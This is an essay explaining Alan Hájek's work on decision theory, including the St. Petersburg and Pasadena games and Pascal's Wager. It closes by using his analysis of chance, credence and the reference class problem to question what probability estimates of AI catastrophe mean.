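# Alan Hájek on expected value, Pascal's mugging and reasoning about risk

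## Who is Alan Hájek, and why does the St. Petersburg game matter to him?

Alan Hájek is a philosopher at the Australian National University (ANU) who works on probability and on decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The standard rule in that field is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Hájek has spent much of his career on cases where the rule gives absurd answers, or no answer. One is the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble that has been a problem for the field since the 18th century. Such puzzles also come up regularly in the work of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that looks for the best ways to improve the world, because the best projects may be long shots at doing a very large amount of good. Its long 2022 podcast interview with Hájek is probably the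 easiest introduction to his views.

He came to the subject through mathematics and statistics. His lecturers wrote equations about "P", and when he asked one of them what probability meant, the lecturer looked at Hájek as if he needed medication and said, "That's a philosophical question." Hájek says he is still asking what P means. He started a master's in statistics but, he told 80,000 Hours, only got as far as photocopying an article for his supervisor and starting to read it. He went travelling instead, met up with a friend who was studying philosophy in western Ontario, and switched to philosophy. AcademicJobs' *Alan Hajek* dates his Princeton doctorate to 1993. He taught at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) until 2004, when the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced his move to ANU in *Philosopher Alan Hajek from Cal Tech to the ANU*.

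Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, recorded the first hour on stage in July 2022 at an Australian conference of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He and Hájek then talked for a few more hours in Hájek's office. The episode came out that October, and the organisation re-released it in February 2025 as a "Classic episode", *Alan Hájek on puzzles and paradoxes in probability and expected value*. It does not discuss AI risk, and Hájek does not seem to have made any public statement on the subject elsewhere. The closest is a mention of AI, though not of its dangers, in the Australian National University's news item *Alan Hajek delivers keynote at AIPS 2025 in Hangzhou* (2025). It reports on a lecture about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different, and says he proposed a new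 way of understanding them in "philosophy, linguistics, AI, and other areas".

### Rules of thumb for finding trouble

Hájek also collects what he calls philosophical heuristics, rules of thumb for finding the weak point in a claim. As a graduate student at Princeton, he noticed that someone who asked a really good question at a talk would ask a similar one three weeks later. He started writing down the patterns, and his list now has hundreds of them. Some philosophers view this with suspicion, as if he were a magician giving away tricks. He replies that chess books also offer rules of thumb, such as castling early, and nobody minds.

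One of his favourite heuristics is "check extreme cases". If somebody claims that every event has a cause, searching through all events for an exception is hard, but looking at the first event is easy, and Hájek says the Big Bang had no cause. Or suppose a philosopher holds that we should believe only in things that cause something, which would be a reason to doubt that numbers exist. Hájek borrows a counterexample from the philosopher David Lewis, which is the whole of history. Events within history cause other events, but history as a whole doesn't cause anything, and few people would want to give up believing in it. The heuristic can also suggest new positions. Hájek thinks one example might be longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now, because it extends our ordinary thinking about consequences to the end of time.

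Wiblin raised the obvious objection that lots of things break down at the extremes and sensible people concentrate on the middle. Hájek answered that we spend our lives among normal cases, so extreme ones don't come naturally to us and we miss the problems there. Wiblin then suggested that failing in a bizarre case matters little for an everyday rule, but a lot for a principle that someone claims is true everywhere. That seems right, and it applies to expected value, which people use both as an everyday rule and as a universal principle.

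Another heuristic is to see the word "the" in neon lights. "The X" presupposes that exactly one X exists. "Do the right thing" therefore misleads if several acts would be fine, or if none would be, as perhaps for Sartre's student, who was torn between going to war and staying with his mother. Hájek makes the same complaint about the instruction to do the thing that maximises expected utility. Two options might tie, or the options might keep getting better without end, so that none is best.

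### The game

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Hájek's set-up the world could be in various states, the chooser gives each state a probability, and an act together with a state determines an outcome. For an act A, then:

EV(A) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × V(A, s)

If a fair coin pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails, the expected value of a flip is ½ × $1 + ½ × $2 = $1.50. Expected utility is calculated the same way, with utility in place of dollars. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to someone, and it need not rise in proportion to money.

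In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and 2^n dollars if it comes on toss n. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds (1/2^n) × 2^n = 1 dollar to the game's expected value. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, so the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite.

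So the rule recommends paying any finite price for a single play, which hardly anyone would do. Half of all plays pay $2, and three-quarters pay $4 or less. Somebody who pays $100 comes out ahead only if the first six tosses are all tails, which happens one time in 64. Hájek also points out that every possible prize is finite, yet the game's expected value is infinite. He compares the game to Lake Wobegon, Garrison Keillor's fictional town where all the children are above average, except that here all the payoffs are below average.

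The philosopher Richard Jeffrey said that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank account. A real casino would have to cap the game, and if it stopped after 40 tosses, the top prize would be about $1.1 trillion and the expected value only $40. Hájek agrees that the offer would be a lie. He doesn't think this rescues the rule, partly because a person would have to be completely certain of the lie, and partly because he thinks it misses the point. He tells a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who heard of a theorem that an orange could be cut up and reassembled into two oranges of the same size. Feynman bet that it was nonsense. When someone explained that the cuts had to be infinitely precise, Feynman protested that he had thought they meant a real orange. Hájek sympathises, but the result is still part of our theory of volume, and he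 has the same niggling feeling about our theory of rational choice.

### Five ways to reply

Hájek sorts the replies by which part of the theory they change. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory replaces the probabilities in the sum with a function of those probabilities. In the 18th century, Bernoulli adjusted the payoffs, arguing that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one.

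Other people replace the formula that combines the two. A drastic replacement is maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome. The worst St. Petersburg prize is $2, so under maximin a sure $3 beats the game. Hájek prefers a subtler alternative, weighted linear utility theory, which the economist Chew introduced and Chris Bottomley and Tim Williamson (not the Oxford epistemologist) developed. A person could also keep the formula but stop insisting on the maximum. Someone who "satisfices" looks for an option that is good enough, and might take $30 and skip the game.

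The remaining reply, which Hájek has defended in print, is to accept the infinite answer. He doesn't think the rival replies are hopeless. But when Wiblin guessed that the revised theories would all have paradoxes of their own, Hájek agreed that they do, and that some of these paradoxes come from a negative version of the same game.

Bernoulli's reply is the most natural of these, but it fails. He proposed that the value of money increases roughly with its logarithm. Using logarithms to base 2, a prize of 2^n dollars has a value of n, so each outcome now contributes n/2^n, and the contributions add up to 2. Since 2 is the logarithm of 4, a person who values money this way and has no other money should trade the game for a sure $4, which looks like a reasonable price.

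Hájek then changes the prizes so that a first head on toss n pays 2^(2^n) dollars. The logarithm of that prize is 2^n and the probability is still 1/2^n, so each outcome again contributes 1.

| First head on toss | Probability | Original prize | Adds to expected log value | New prize | Adds to expected log value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1/2 | $4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 1/2 | $16 | 1 |
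| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 3/8 | $256 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 1/4 | $65,536 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | 5/32 | $4,294,967,296 | 1 |
| All tosses | 1 | | 2 | | infinite |

The same problem arises for any utility function without an upper limit, not just a logarithmic one. If utility has no upper limit, then for every n there is some prize worth at least 2^n units of utility, and a St. Petersburg game with those prizes has infinite expected utility. If utility rises more slowly, the prizes just have to grow faster. Bernoulli's reply therefore works only if utility has an upper limit.

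### Why he resists a ceiling

Many distinguished people accept that limit, including the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Aumann. Hájek grants that it may even be true of human beings, who have finite heads and probably reach a saturation point. But he objects that it looks arbitrary as a principle. Length, volume and time have no upper bound. When a quantity does have one, such as 360 degrees for an angle or 1 for a probability, we can usually say what it is and why, but nobody can do this for utility.

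He adds that someone's utility could depend on one of the unbounded quantities. A student of his at Caltech claimed to hate his hometown so much that his utility was his distance from it. The student was joking, and I doubt the case would trouble many defenders of a ceiling on utility, since they can reply that nobody's desires work like that.

His population example is harder to dismiss. Suppose the prizes are people living good lives instead of dollars: two if the first toss lands heads, four if the first head comes on the second toss, and so on. To block the paradox with a ceiling, someone has to say that extra people count for less and less as the population grows. Hájek wants each new person to count equally. Wiblin pointed out that if they don't, the value of one more person on Earth might, strangely, depend on how many aliens there are. The example assumes that the value of a population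 is a sum over its members, which someone who cares about average wellbeing would reject. But a ceiling is hard to accept for anyone who does add up value across people, even if it fairly describes how much one person can enjoy money.

### The case for accepting the infinite answer

Hájek's positive argument starts from finite games. From here on, prizes are measured in units of utility, so the declining value of money no longer matters. One version of the game ends without a prize if no head has appeared by toss 10. It has ten possible winning outcomes, each adding 1 to the game's expected value, so the game is worth 10. A game with a limit of 11 tosses is worth 11, one with a limit of 12 is worth 12, and so on.

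However the coin lands, the full game pays at least as much as any of these, and with some probability it pays more. Philosophers call this dominance, and preferring the dominant option is one of the least controversial principles of choice. So the full game is better than something worth 10, something worth 11, or anything else with a finite value. Hájek says this is a reason to value it infinitely.

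The dominance step is hard to fault, but the starting assumption that expected utility theory gives the right values for the finite games is weaker. The version that stops at toss 1,000 has an expected utility of 1,000, although the chance of winning more than that is about one in 512. Somebody who would refuse to pay 1,000 for this finite game already disagrees with the theory. Buchak's theory can allow for such a refusal, and so can a ceiling on utility, because the prizes then cannot keep doubling. Hájek has shown that a person who accepts the theory for every finite game, with no limit on utility, has no good grounds for putting a finite limit on the value of the full game.

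Someone who accepts the answer should give up any finite amount of utility for one play, knowing that they will very probably get back a handful of units. They should then trade whatever they win for another play, since every prize is finite and a new game is worth more. The answer also creates a problem for the argument from dominance. If one unit is added to every prize, dominance makes the new game better than the old one, but both have infinite expected utility, so comparing expected utilities doesn't rank the new game higher. Someone who was persuaded by dominance would need a finer theory to keep it.

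The commitment also applies to finite cases. If utility has no ceiling, then for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to give the gamble the higher expected value. This is fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a good enough outcome beats any sure, modest good. The show notes from 80,000 Hours build up to it in steps. Saving one life for sure seems worse than a 50% chance of saving three, and that seems worse than a 25% chance of saving nine. After twenty steps, the offer is a chance of saving 3,486,784,401 lives. The notes give the chance as 0.00000009%, which looks like a slip, since twenty halvings leave roughly one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is then about 3,300, far more than the one life saved for sure.

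Hájek is somewhat tentative about these views. He told Wiblin that he bites the bullet "at least in print", and when Wiblin objected that this gives little guidance about what to do, Hájek said only that he still found the dominance reasoning attractive. 80,000 Hours describes him as leaning towards keeping expected value and looking to the probabilities to limit the problems it causes. On that approach, someone facing the offer of three and a half billion lives would ask whether the chance is really as high as one in a million before giving up the rule.

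## Can a tiny credence in an infinite or undefined payoff spoil every choice?

Jeffrey's reply to the St. Petersburg game was that only a liar would offer it. This helps only someone who is completely certain that the offer is a lie. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hájek imagined someone whose credence (degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) that the offer is genuine is 0.000000000001. We would ordinarily say that this person thinks the offer is a lie, but a trillionth of infinity is still infinity, so the offer still has infinite expected value for them.

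Lowering the credence doesn't help unless it reaches exactly zero, and Hájek presents this as a dilemma. Anyone with a positive credence in the game is practically irrational, because whatever they do today, there is some chance that they will end up playing. Every option therefore has infinite expected value, and none is better than any other. Assigning zero credence is theoretically irrational, because it means treating the game as a contradiction when there is only strong evidence against it.

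A credence of zero violates regularity, the principle that whatever is possible should get a probability above zero. Hájek gathered some of the arguments for regularity in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). The usual rules for updating on evidence leave a credence of zero at zero, so a person who starts there could watch the stranger pay out a fortune and still give the offer no credence. Abner Shimony also showed that people who violate regularity will accept bets that they might lose and cannot win. For instance, someone with zero credence in the offer should accept a bet that costs them $1,000 if the offer is genuine and pays nothing if it isn't. Regularity is disputed, partly because some possible events seem to have probability zero, but it is at least a reason to hesitate before ruling the game out.

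### Pascal's Wager

The same arithmetic drives a much older argument. Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, so he asked whether believing was a good bet. Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* mentions similar arguments from 1637 and 1638, a few years before Pascal's. What was new was that Pascal set it out as a problem of choice under uncertainty. In modern terms it looks like this, where p is the chooser's credence that God exists and a, b and c are any finite numbers:

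| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | a | ∞ |
| Wager against God | b | c | finite |

Pascal knew that people can't just decide to believe, so wagering for God means living in a way that fosters belief, and keeping it up until death. The argument's three premises are that the utilities are as in the table, that rationality requires p to be above zero, and that rationality requires us to maximise expected utility. The expected utility of wagering for God is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a, which is infinite however small p is, while the expected utility of wagering against is finite. So rationality seems to require wagering for God.

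Most critics have attacked Pascal's premises. Diderot pointed out that there may be more than one god, and William James pointed out that God might not reward people who believe for mercenary reasons. Hájek grants Pascal all three premises and argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made versions of this point before him.

Suppose you toss a fair coin, and wager for God if it lands heads and against if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this a mixed strategy. Its expected utility is ½ × ∞ plus ½ × something finite, which is infinite, so it does just as well as wagering for God outright, as Pascal advises. The same is true if you buy one ticket in a billion-ticket lottery and wager for God only if it wins, because a billionth of infinity is still infinity. You could even wager for God only if a meteor passes through a mountain by quantum tunnelling,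 and your expected utility would still be infinite.

Even without the lottery ticket, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God, whether you ignore the question and go for a beer or practise devil worship to avoid believing. If q is the probability that an act leads to wagering for God, its expected utility is q × ∞ + (1 − q) × something finite, which is infinite for every q above zero. Pascal's argument was powerful because the size of the credence made no difference, but this also gives every act the same expected utility. The argument therefore fails, because its premises do not favour belief over anything else.

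One could object that Hájek has attacked a premise rather than the argument's validity, because the table should have had more rows. He replies that decision theorists normally list only the basic options and take the mixtures for granted, and that it may not matter much whether we call the argument invalid or its premise false. I think he is right that the distinction matters little. Either way, infinite utility has made practical reasoning useless, and Hájek thinks this refutes using infinite utilities in this naive way.

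### Can the Wager be repaired?

The natural reply is that outright belief gives a better chance of salvation than a coin toss does. George Schlesinger proposed a tiebreaker along these lines, which is to choose the act most likely to win the prize when several acts have infinite expected utility. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson cite a comparison that makes the tiebreaker hard to reject. A 0.9 chance of an infinite good is surely better than a 0.1 chance of the same good, even though both have infinite expected utility.

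Hájek finds the tiebreaker plausible, but says that it is an extra premise Pascal never stated and that he would like to see a general rule behind it. Wiblin noticed another problem in the interview. If every act has some chance of an infinite payoff, every choice is a tie, so the tiebreaker decides them all and ordinary expected value plays no part. A person would have to choose a restaurant by asking which one made salvation very slightly more likely.

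Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defended the original argument without a tiebreaker. Suppose you roll a die, intending to believe only if it lands on 1, and it lands on 4. You are now an unbeliever facing the same decision as before. If rolling was rational the first time, you should keep rolling until you get a 1. Since you can foresee that you will end up believing, you might as well believe now.

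Hájek had anticipated something like this in an endnote, where he said that if the coin lands the wrong way, your expectation does not change, since it is still infinite whatever you do next. Monton answers with the example of a raffle ticket that has a 10% chance of winning $500. The ticket is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it loses.

Monton is right about the ticket, but the endnote's argument works even if the old die roll has lost its value. It requires only that whatever you do next has some chance of leading to belief. Going for a beer after a failed roll is then as good as rolling again. Monton accepts this in his closing caveats. For people who might come to believe without trying, he says, nothing in his paper provides a reason to try. He also adds a strategy of his own, planning to start believing in 50 years' time, which his argument can't block. So his reply works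 against the coin and the die for people who can choose whether to believe, but it doesn't answer Hájek's more general objection.

Paul Bartha's repair goes deeper, because it changes how we measure utility. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, replaces the utility of a single option with a ratio that compares two options, A and B, against a baseline Z:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

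Let B be salvation, let Z be an ordinary life, and let A be a gamble that gives salvation with probability q and an ordinary life otherwise. With finite numbers, the top of the fraction is q times the bottom, so the ratio is q. If salvation is infinitely good, we can't do the division, but Bartha keeps this result by treating the ratios themselves as the basic quantities. Relative to salvation, the coin toss then scores ½ and the lottery ticket a billionth. Hájek told 80,000 Hours that Schlesinger's rule follows from this theory, which gives the rule the foundation it lacked. The theory doesn't make choices about dinner any easier, though, because ordinary pleasures score zero relative to salvation, so a tiny difference in the chance of salvation still outweighs all of them.

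Hájek had already offered four valid versions of the Wager. In each, halving the chance of salvation lowers the expected value.

- Salvation could be worth ω, an infinite number in John Conway's system of surreal numbers. In that system ω/2 is smaller than ω, so the coin toss is worse than belief. However, the system also contains infinitely small numbers, and a sceptic whose credence in God is 1/ω gets an expected value of just 1 from the prize.
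- There could be two kinds of value, earthly and heavenly. We compare options by heavenly value first and look at earthly value only if there is a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter.
- Salvation could be a finite pleasure that lasts forever, and we could compare average utility over all of time. Salvation then scores 1, and any life that ends scores 0.
- Salvation could simply be finite but enormous. Only finitely many people will ever live, so among those with an ordinary positive credence in God, someone has the lowest. The prize only has to be big enough to persuade that person.

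Hájek thinks that none of these would have satisfied Pascal, who wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it" and believed that nothing could be better than salvation. Each allows for something better: ω + 1 is greater than ω, a finite prize could be bigger, an eternal pleasure could be more intense, and a third kind of value could trump the heavenly kind. Pascal needs a quantity that stays the same when we add to it but shrinks when we halve it, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one.

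This is an objection to the reformulations as readings of Pascal, so someone who doesn't share his theology can ignore it. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers argue that we should give up the idea that salvation is the best possible thing before we give up preferring a 0.9 chance of it to a 0.1 chance. The finite version is then the most worrying of the four, because it keeps nearly all of the original's force without using infinity.

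### The Pasadena game

An expectation can also fail to exist. In 2004 Harris Nover and Hájek introduced the Pasadena game, which uses the same coin as the St. Petersburg game but has penalties as well as prizes. If the first head comes on toss n, the payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n dollars, so the player wins if n is odd and pays if n is even. As before, we can treat dollars as units of utility. The last column of the table shows a second game, Altadena, whose payoff is a dollar higher for every n.

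| First head on toss | Probability | Pasadena payoff | Adds to expected value | Altadena payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2.00 | 1 | $3.00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2.00 | −1/2 | −$1.00 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $2.67 | 1/3 | $3.67 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4.00 | −1/4 | −$3.00 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $6.40 | 1/5 | $7.40 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −$10.67 | −1/6 | −$9.67 |

If we add the contributions from the top, we get 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., which equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But the total depends on the order. If we instead take one positive term and then two negative ones, we get 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., which has the same terms but adds up to half as much, about 0.35.

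In fact, we can get any total we like by reordering the terms. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. To reach 100, we add positive terms until the sum passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below, and keep alternating. The terms shrink toward zero, so the sum closes in on 100. Other arrangements give plus or minus infinity. The game therefore has no expected value, and the standard theory doesn't determine whether to pay to play it or pay to avoid it.

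Nover and Hájek deny that any order for adding up the expected value is special, including the order of the tosses. In *Putting Expectations in Order*, Baker argues that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order. I find Nover and Hájek more convincing, because only one of the outcomes will happen, and we could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities on a wheel with infinitely many segments, where no segment comes first.

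The Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands, so it is obviously better. But neither game has an expected value, so comparing expected values can't rank Altadena higher. Terrence Fine showed in 2008 that the standard axioms even allow someone to prefer Pasadena. Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, treat that as a reductio and call for new axioms.

Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008) handles this case by comparing two options state by state and taking the expected value of the difference. Altadena minus Pasadena is $1 in every state, so Altadena is better by $1. But the theory assigns no value to Pasadena itself, because the difference between playing and getting nothing is just the original list of payoffs. It also fails if each game uses its own coin, since the differences are then a mixture of ever larger gains and losses. In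 *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek concluded that this theory and Bartha's both help, but neither solves all the problems.

### Does the long run give it a price?

Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), looked for a price for the Pasadena game by considering repeated play. As the number of plays grows, the probability that a player's average winnings differ from 0.69 by more than a given margin, however small, approaches zero. Easwaran calls 0.69 the game's weak expectation. Someone who keeps paying slightly more than this to play will very probably end up behind, so he argues that the weak expectation should guide a single play too. Altadena's weak expectation is 1.69, so it correctly ranks above Pasadena.

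However, Easwaran also proved that the average never settles down. If someone plays forever, it will, with probability one, rise above any given number at some point and fall below any given number at another. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, use this kind of instability against him. His price depends on ignoring very unlikely outcomes. But ignoring a tiny probability of huge losses makes the game infinitely good, and ignoring a tiny probability of huge wins makes it infinitely bad. They prefer to put a ceiling on utility, which Hájek has already rejected. The ceiling gives every such game a value, though different people may value a single play differently.

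In *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (2011), J. McKenzie Alexander modified the Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation, which concerns repeated plays, can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth, and that we shouldn't use it for that without further information. This seems right to me, because being ahead after a million plays is a good reason to agree to a million plays but not a reason to play just once.

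Nicholas Smith's solution openly lets people ignore sufficiently unlikely outcomes. As Hájek and Jackson report it, his principle is that every gamble has some probability threshold above zero, and a rational person need not consider outcomes less likely than that. Cutting the Pasadena table off after 20 rows gives a value of about 0.67, which looks sensible. But the principle permits people to ignore unlikely outcomes without requiring it. Unless Smith adds something, they could ignore the unlikely penalties and keep the unlikely prizes, which brings back Sprenger and Heesen's problem.

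Hájek replied to Smith and another critic, Jeremy Gwiazda, in 2014. He thought both were revising decision theory, and he asked what role small probabilities, idealisation and computer simulations of infinite games should play in it. He did not accept Smith's principle, which is relevant to his practical advice.

### Pizza or Chinese food

Nobody is likely to be offered the Pasadena game, but Hájek argues that a small credence in it is enough to cause trouble. Suppose you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and you think there is a tiny probability, e, that the evening will end with a Pasadena game. Then:

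EV(pizza) = (1 − e) × (value of the pizza evening) + e × (value of the Pasadena game)

The last term is undefined, so the whole sum is too, and the same goes for the expected utility of Chinese food. Pascal's infinity left the two dinners tied, since both had infinite expected utility, but now pizza isn't better than Chinese food, or worse, or equally good, even if you love pizza and can't stand Chinese food.

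Colyvan's method can help if the same game would follow either dinner with exactly the same probability. The game then cancels out when we take the difference, and you can choose the pizza. But if you think the game is even slightly more likely after one dinner, part of it is left over and the difference is undefined again. It would be odd if the choice of dinner depended on those two credences being exactly equal.

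Wiblin asked how comfortable he should feel about using expected value in ordinary life. Hájek said that for practical purposes "you have to be dogmatic" and give the crazy cases probability zero. Another option, which he said he had heard from a statistician, is to leave those cases out of your model of the world, so you never assign the Pasadena game a probability. He compared this to Hume, who left his philosophical problems behind when he went out to play billiards.

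This advice doesn't solve the dilemma. Leaving the game out of the model has the same effect on your choice as giving it probability zero, which Hájek called theoretically irrational. He recommends leaving it out for everyday decisions, but still thinks decision theory needs a better answer. He also accepts that the advice is harder to apply to Pascal's Wager than to a casino game. Many people believe in a source of infinite utility, so they can't set it aside as a philosopher's invention.

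## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Hájek's practical advice was to give the crazy cases probability zero. That again raises the question he asked his lecturer about what such a number means. The question is hardest to answer for an event that would happen at most once, such as the end of humanity.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced he had resigned over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals we want), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger said of the risk, "I personally think it is greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026).

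In the 80,000 Hours interview Hájek distinguished chance, credence and evidential probability, and Hubinger's sentence makes a different claim under each.

A chance exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. Hájek's example is a radium atom, which has a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. If Hubinger meant a chance, he was describing a fact of this kind, which everybody could be wrong about. Hájek mentions the view that physics is deterministic and every chance is really zero or one. On that view, "greater than 10 percent" is true only if extinction is already certain.

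Hubinger seems to have been reporting a credence, since he said "I personally think". If so, his claim is about his own degree of belief, and a colleague whose credence is 1% doesn't contradict him. He may instead have meant evidential probability, which measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. In that case, if the colleague has the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged how strong that support is.

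Hájek sees a spectrum between credence and evidential probability, and finds both ends too extreme. At the permissive end, any credences are fine if they obey the probability axioms, even certainty that a meteor is about to pass through the lecture theatre by quantum tunnelling. At the strict end, only one number is correct given the evidence, and a person who says 71.2% when the answer is 71.1% has made a mistake.

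The permissive end also reminds him of anchoring bias. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a rigged roulette wheel stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. People who saw the lower number gave lower estimates, although they knew it was irrelevant. On the permissive view, a person may start from any coherent credences, and the starting point still affects the answer after they have updated on evidence. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, enough evidence removes this effect. Hájek answers with Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. In the case of extinction, that could happen before enough evidence arrives.

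### Why frequencies can't supply the number

Frequentism would avoid all this by identifying probability with how often something happens. If a coin lands heads in half of its tosses, the probability of heads is one half. Hájek thinks this may still be the most popular account among scientists. He wrote a paper with thirty arguments against it, then split it into two papers of fifteen arguments each because it was twice as long as the journal could publish.

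One version of frequentism defines an event's probability as the proportion of actual trials in which it happens. A coin tossed once then has a probability of heads of either zero or one, and a coin tossed an odd number of times cannot be fair, because exactly half the tosses can't be heads. Human extinction is like the single toss, so its probability would be one if it happens and zero if it doesn't, and an estimate of 10% would always be wrong.

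The other version defines an event's probability as how often it would happen over a long or infinite run of trials. Hájek asks what it would mean to toss the 20-cent coin in his pocket infinitely many times, since the coin would disintegrate first. For AI, we would have to imagine a long series of Earths, each developing AI from the same starting point. If the copies are exact and physics is deterministic, they all end the same way. If they may differ, the frequency depends on which differences we allow, and we can't determine that from facts about our own Earth.

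His most general objection, which applies to both versions, is that a probability is compatible with any frequency, so it can't be the same thing as a frequency. For example, a fair coin could land heads every time. The probability of that in n tosses is 1/2^n, the same as for any other exact sequence.

### Which comparison to use

A person dies only once, so insurers estimate the probability of someone's death by counting deaths among similar people. But everyone belongs to many groups. John Venn, the 19th-century logician, asked how probable it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to 61. The proportion who live that long is different among fifty-year-old Englishmen than among consumptives. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem.

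People who argue about AI often run into the reference class problem, in which the probability of an event depends on which past cases it is compared with. Our species has survived all of the roughly 30,000 decades it has existed, which suggests a risk per decade of about 1 in 30,000 at most. The economist Robin Hanson has compared advanced AI with the arrival of farming and of industry, and humanity survived both. A more worried person could point to the other human species that were alive when ours spread across the world, all of which are now extinct. Each comparison fits the coming decade under some description, and the resulting estimates range from almost no risk to near certainty.

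In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on people's estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from many past accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no suitable class of past events for extinction by AI.

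Wiblin said in the interview that people call a 1.5% probability of nuclear war in 2027 silly because it has never happened. He replies that every event is unprecedented if you describe it exactly enough. Hájek agreed, and added that the task is to find a level of detail that is informative but still allows a probability. The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs forecasting contests, replies in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that we can check a forecaster who answers many unrelated one-off questions by seeing whether events they gave a 10% chance happened about a tenth of the time.

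Alexander's reply shows that numbers for one-off events can carry information. But it also relies on a reference class, the forecaster's other predictions, and a good record on elections may be weak evidence of accuracy about superintelligence. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that in machine learning, making many predictions at once eases the problem, and that purely statistical tools can reduce it efficiently but can't solve it for an individual case. Extinction is an individual case, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecast.

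*The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the reference class problem, usually blamed on frequentists, also affects the rival interpretations of probability. The classical interpretation, for example, divides probability equally among the possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The probability that AI destroys humanity is then one half if the only possibilities are that it does or it doesn't, but one fifth if we list four ways of surviving and one way of being destroyed. Someone who thinks of probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result must likewise say which set-up they mean.

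A person can escape this problem by saying that their credence is just whatever it is. Hájek calls accounts that allow this "no-theory theories" because they leave out what would make a probability worth following. His criticism seems to apply to Hubinger's estimate. If the estimate only reflects how Hubinger feels, other people have little reason to act on it. If he has grounds for it, we can ask why he chose those grounds and not others.

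### Putting the condition inside the probability

Hájek's own answer is that the reference class should be part of the probability. Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman, and another given that he has tuberculosis. These don't conflict, because neither is his unconditional probability of reaching 61.

This answer takes conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as basic. The standard theory, due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, instead defines it from unconditional probabilities:

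P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), Hájek argued that the conditional probability of A given B can't be defined as the ratio P(A and B)/P(B). Suppose someone throws a dart at random. The probability that it hits the bullseye, given that it hits the exact centre of the board, is obviously 1. But the dart could hit uncountably many points, and the probability of hitting any particular one is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. The formula fails in the same way if the condition is that a radium atom decays at exactly noon. It also fails if P(B) is undefined. We can be sure that a fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads given that someone tosses it, even if we have no probability for whether anyone will.

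Mathematicians have more sophisticated ways of handling zero probabilities, including one from Kolmogorov himself, and others add infinitely small numbers so that every possible event can have a positive probability. Hájek accepts that the debate is still open. Undefined probabilities seem harder to fix, since a richer number system doesn't supply the missing values.

Taking conditional probability as basic removes the contradiction between Smith's two probabilities, but someone selling him insurance still has to choose a premium. The usual advice is to condition on everything we know. For Smith, that may narrow the reference class until it contains only him, and for AI in 2026 it leaves no past cases to count. We therefore still need judgement to pick the number. Hájek recognised this when he said that the practical side of the problem remains.

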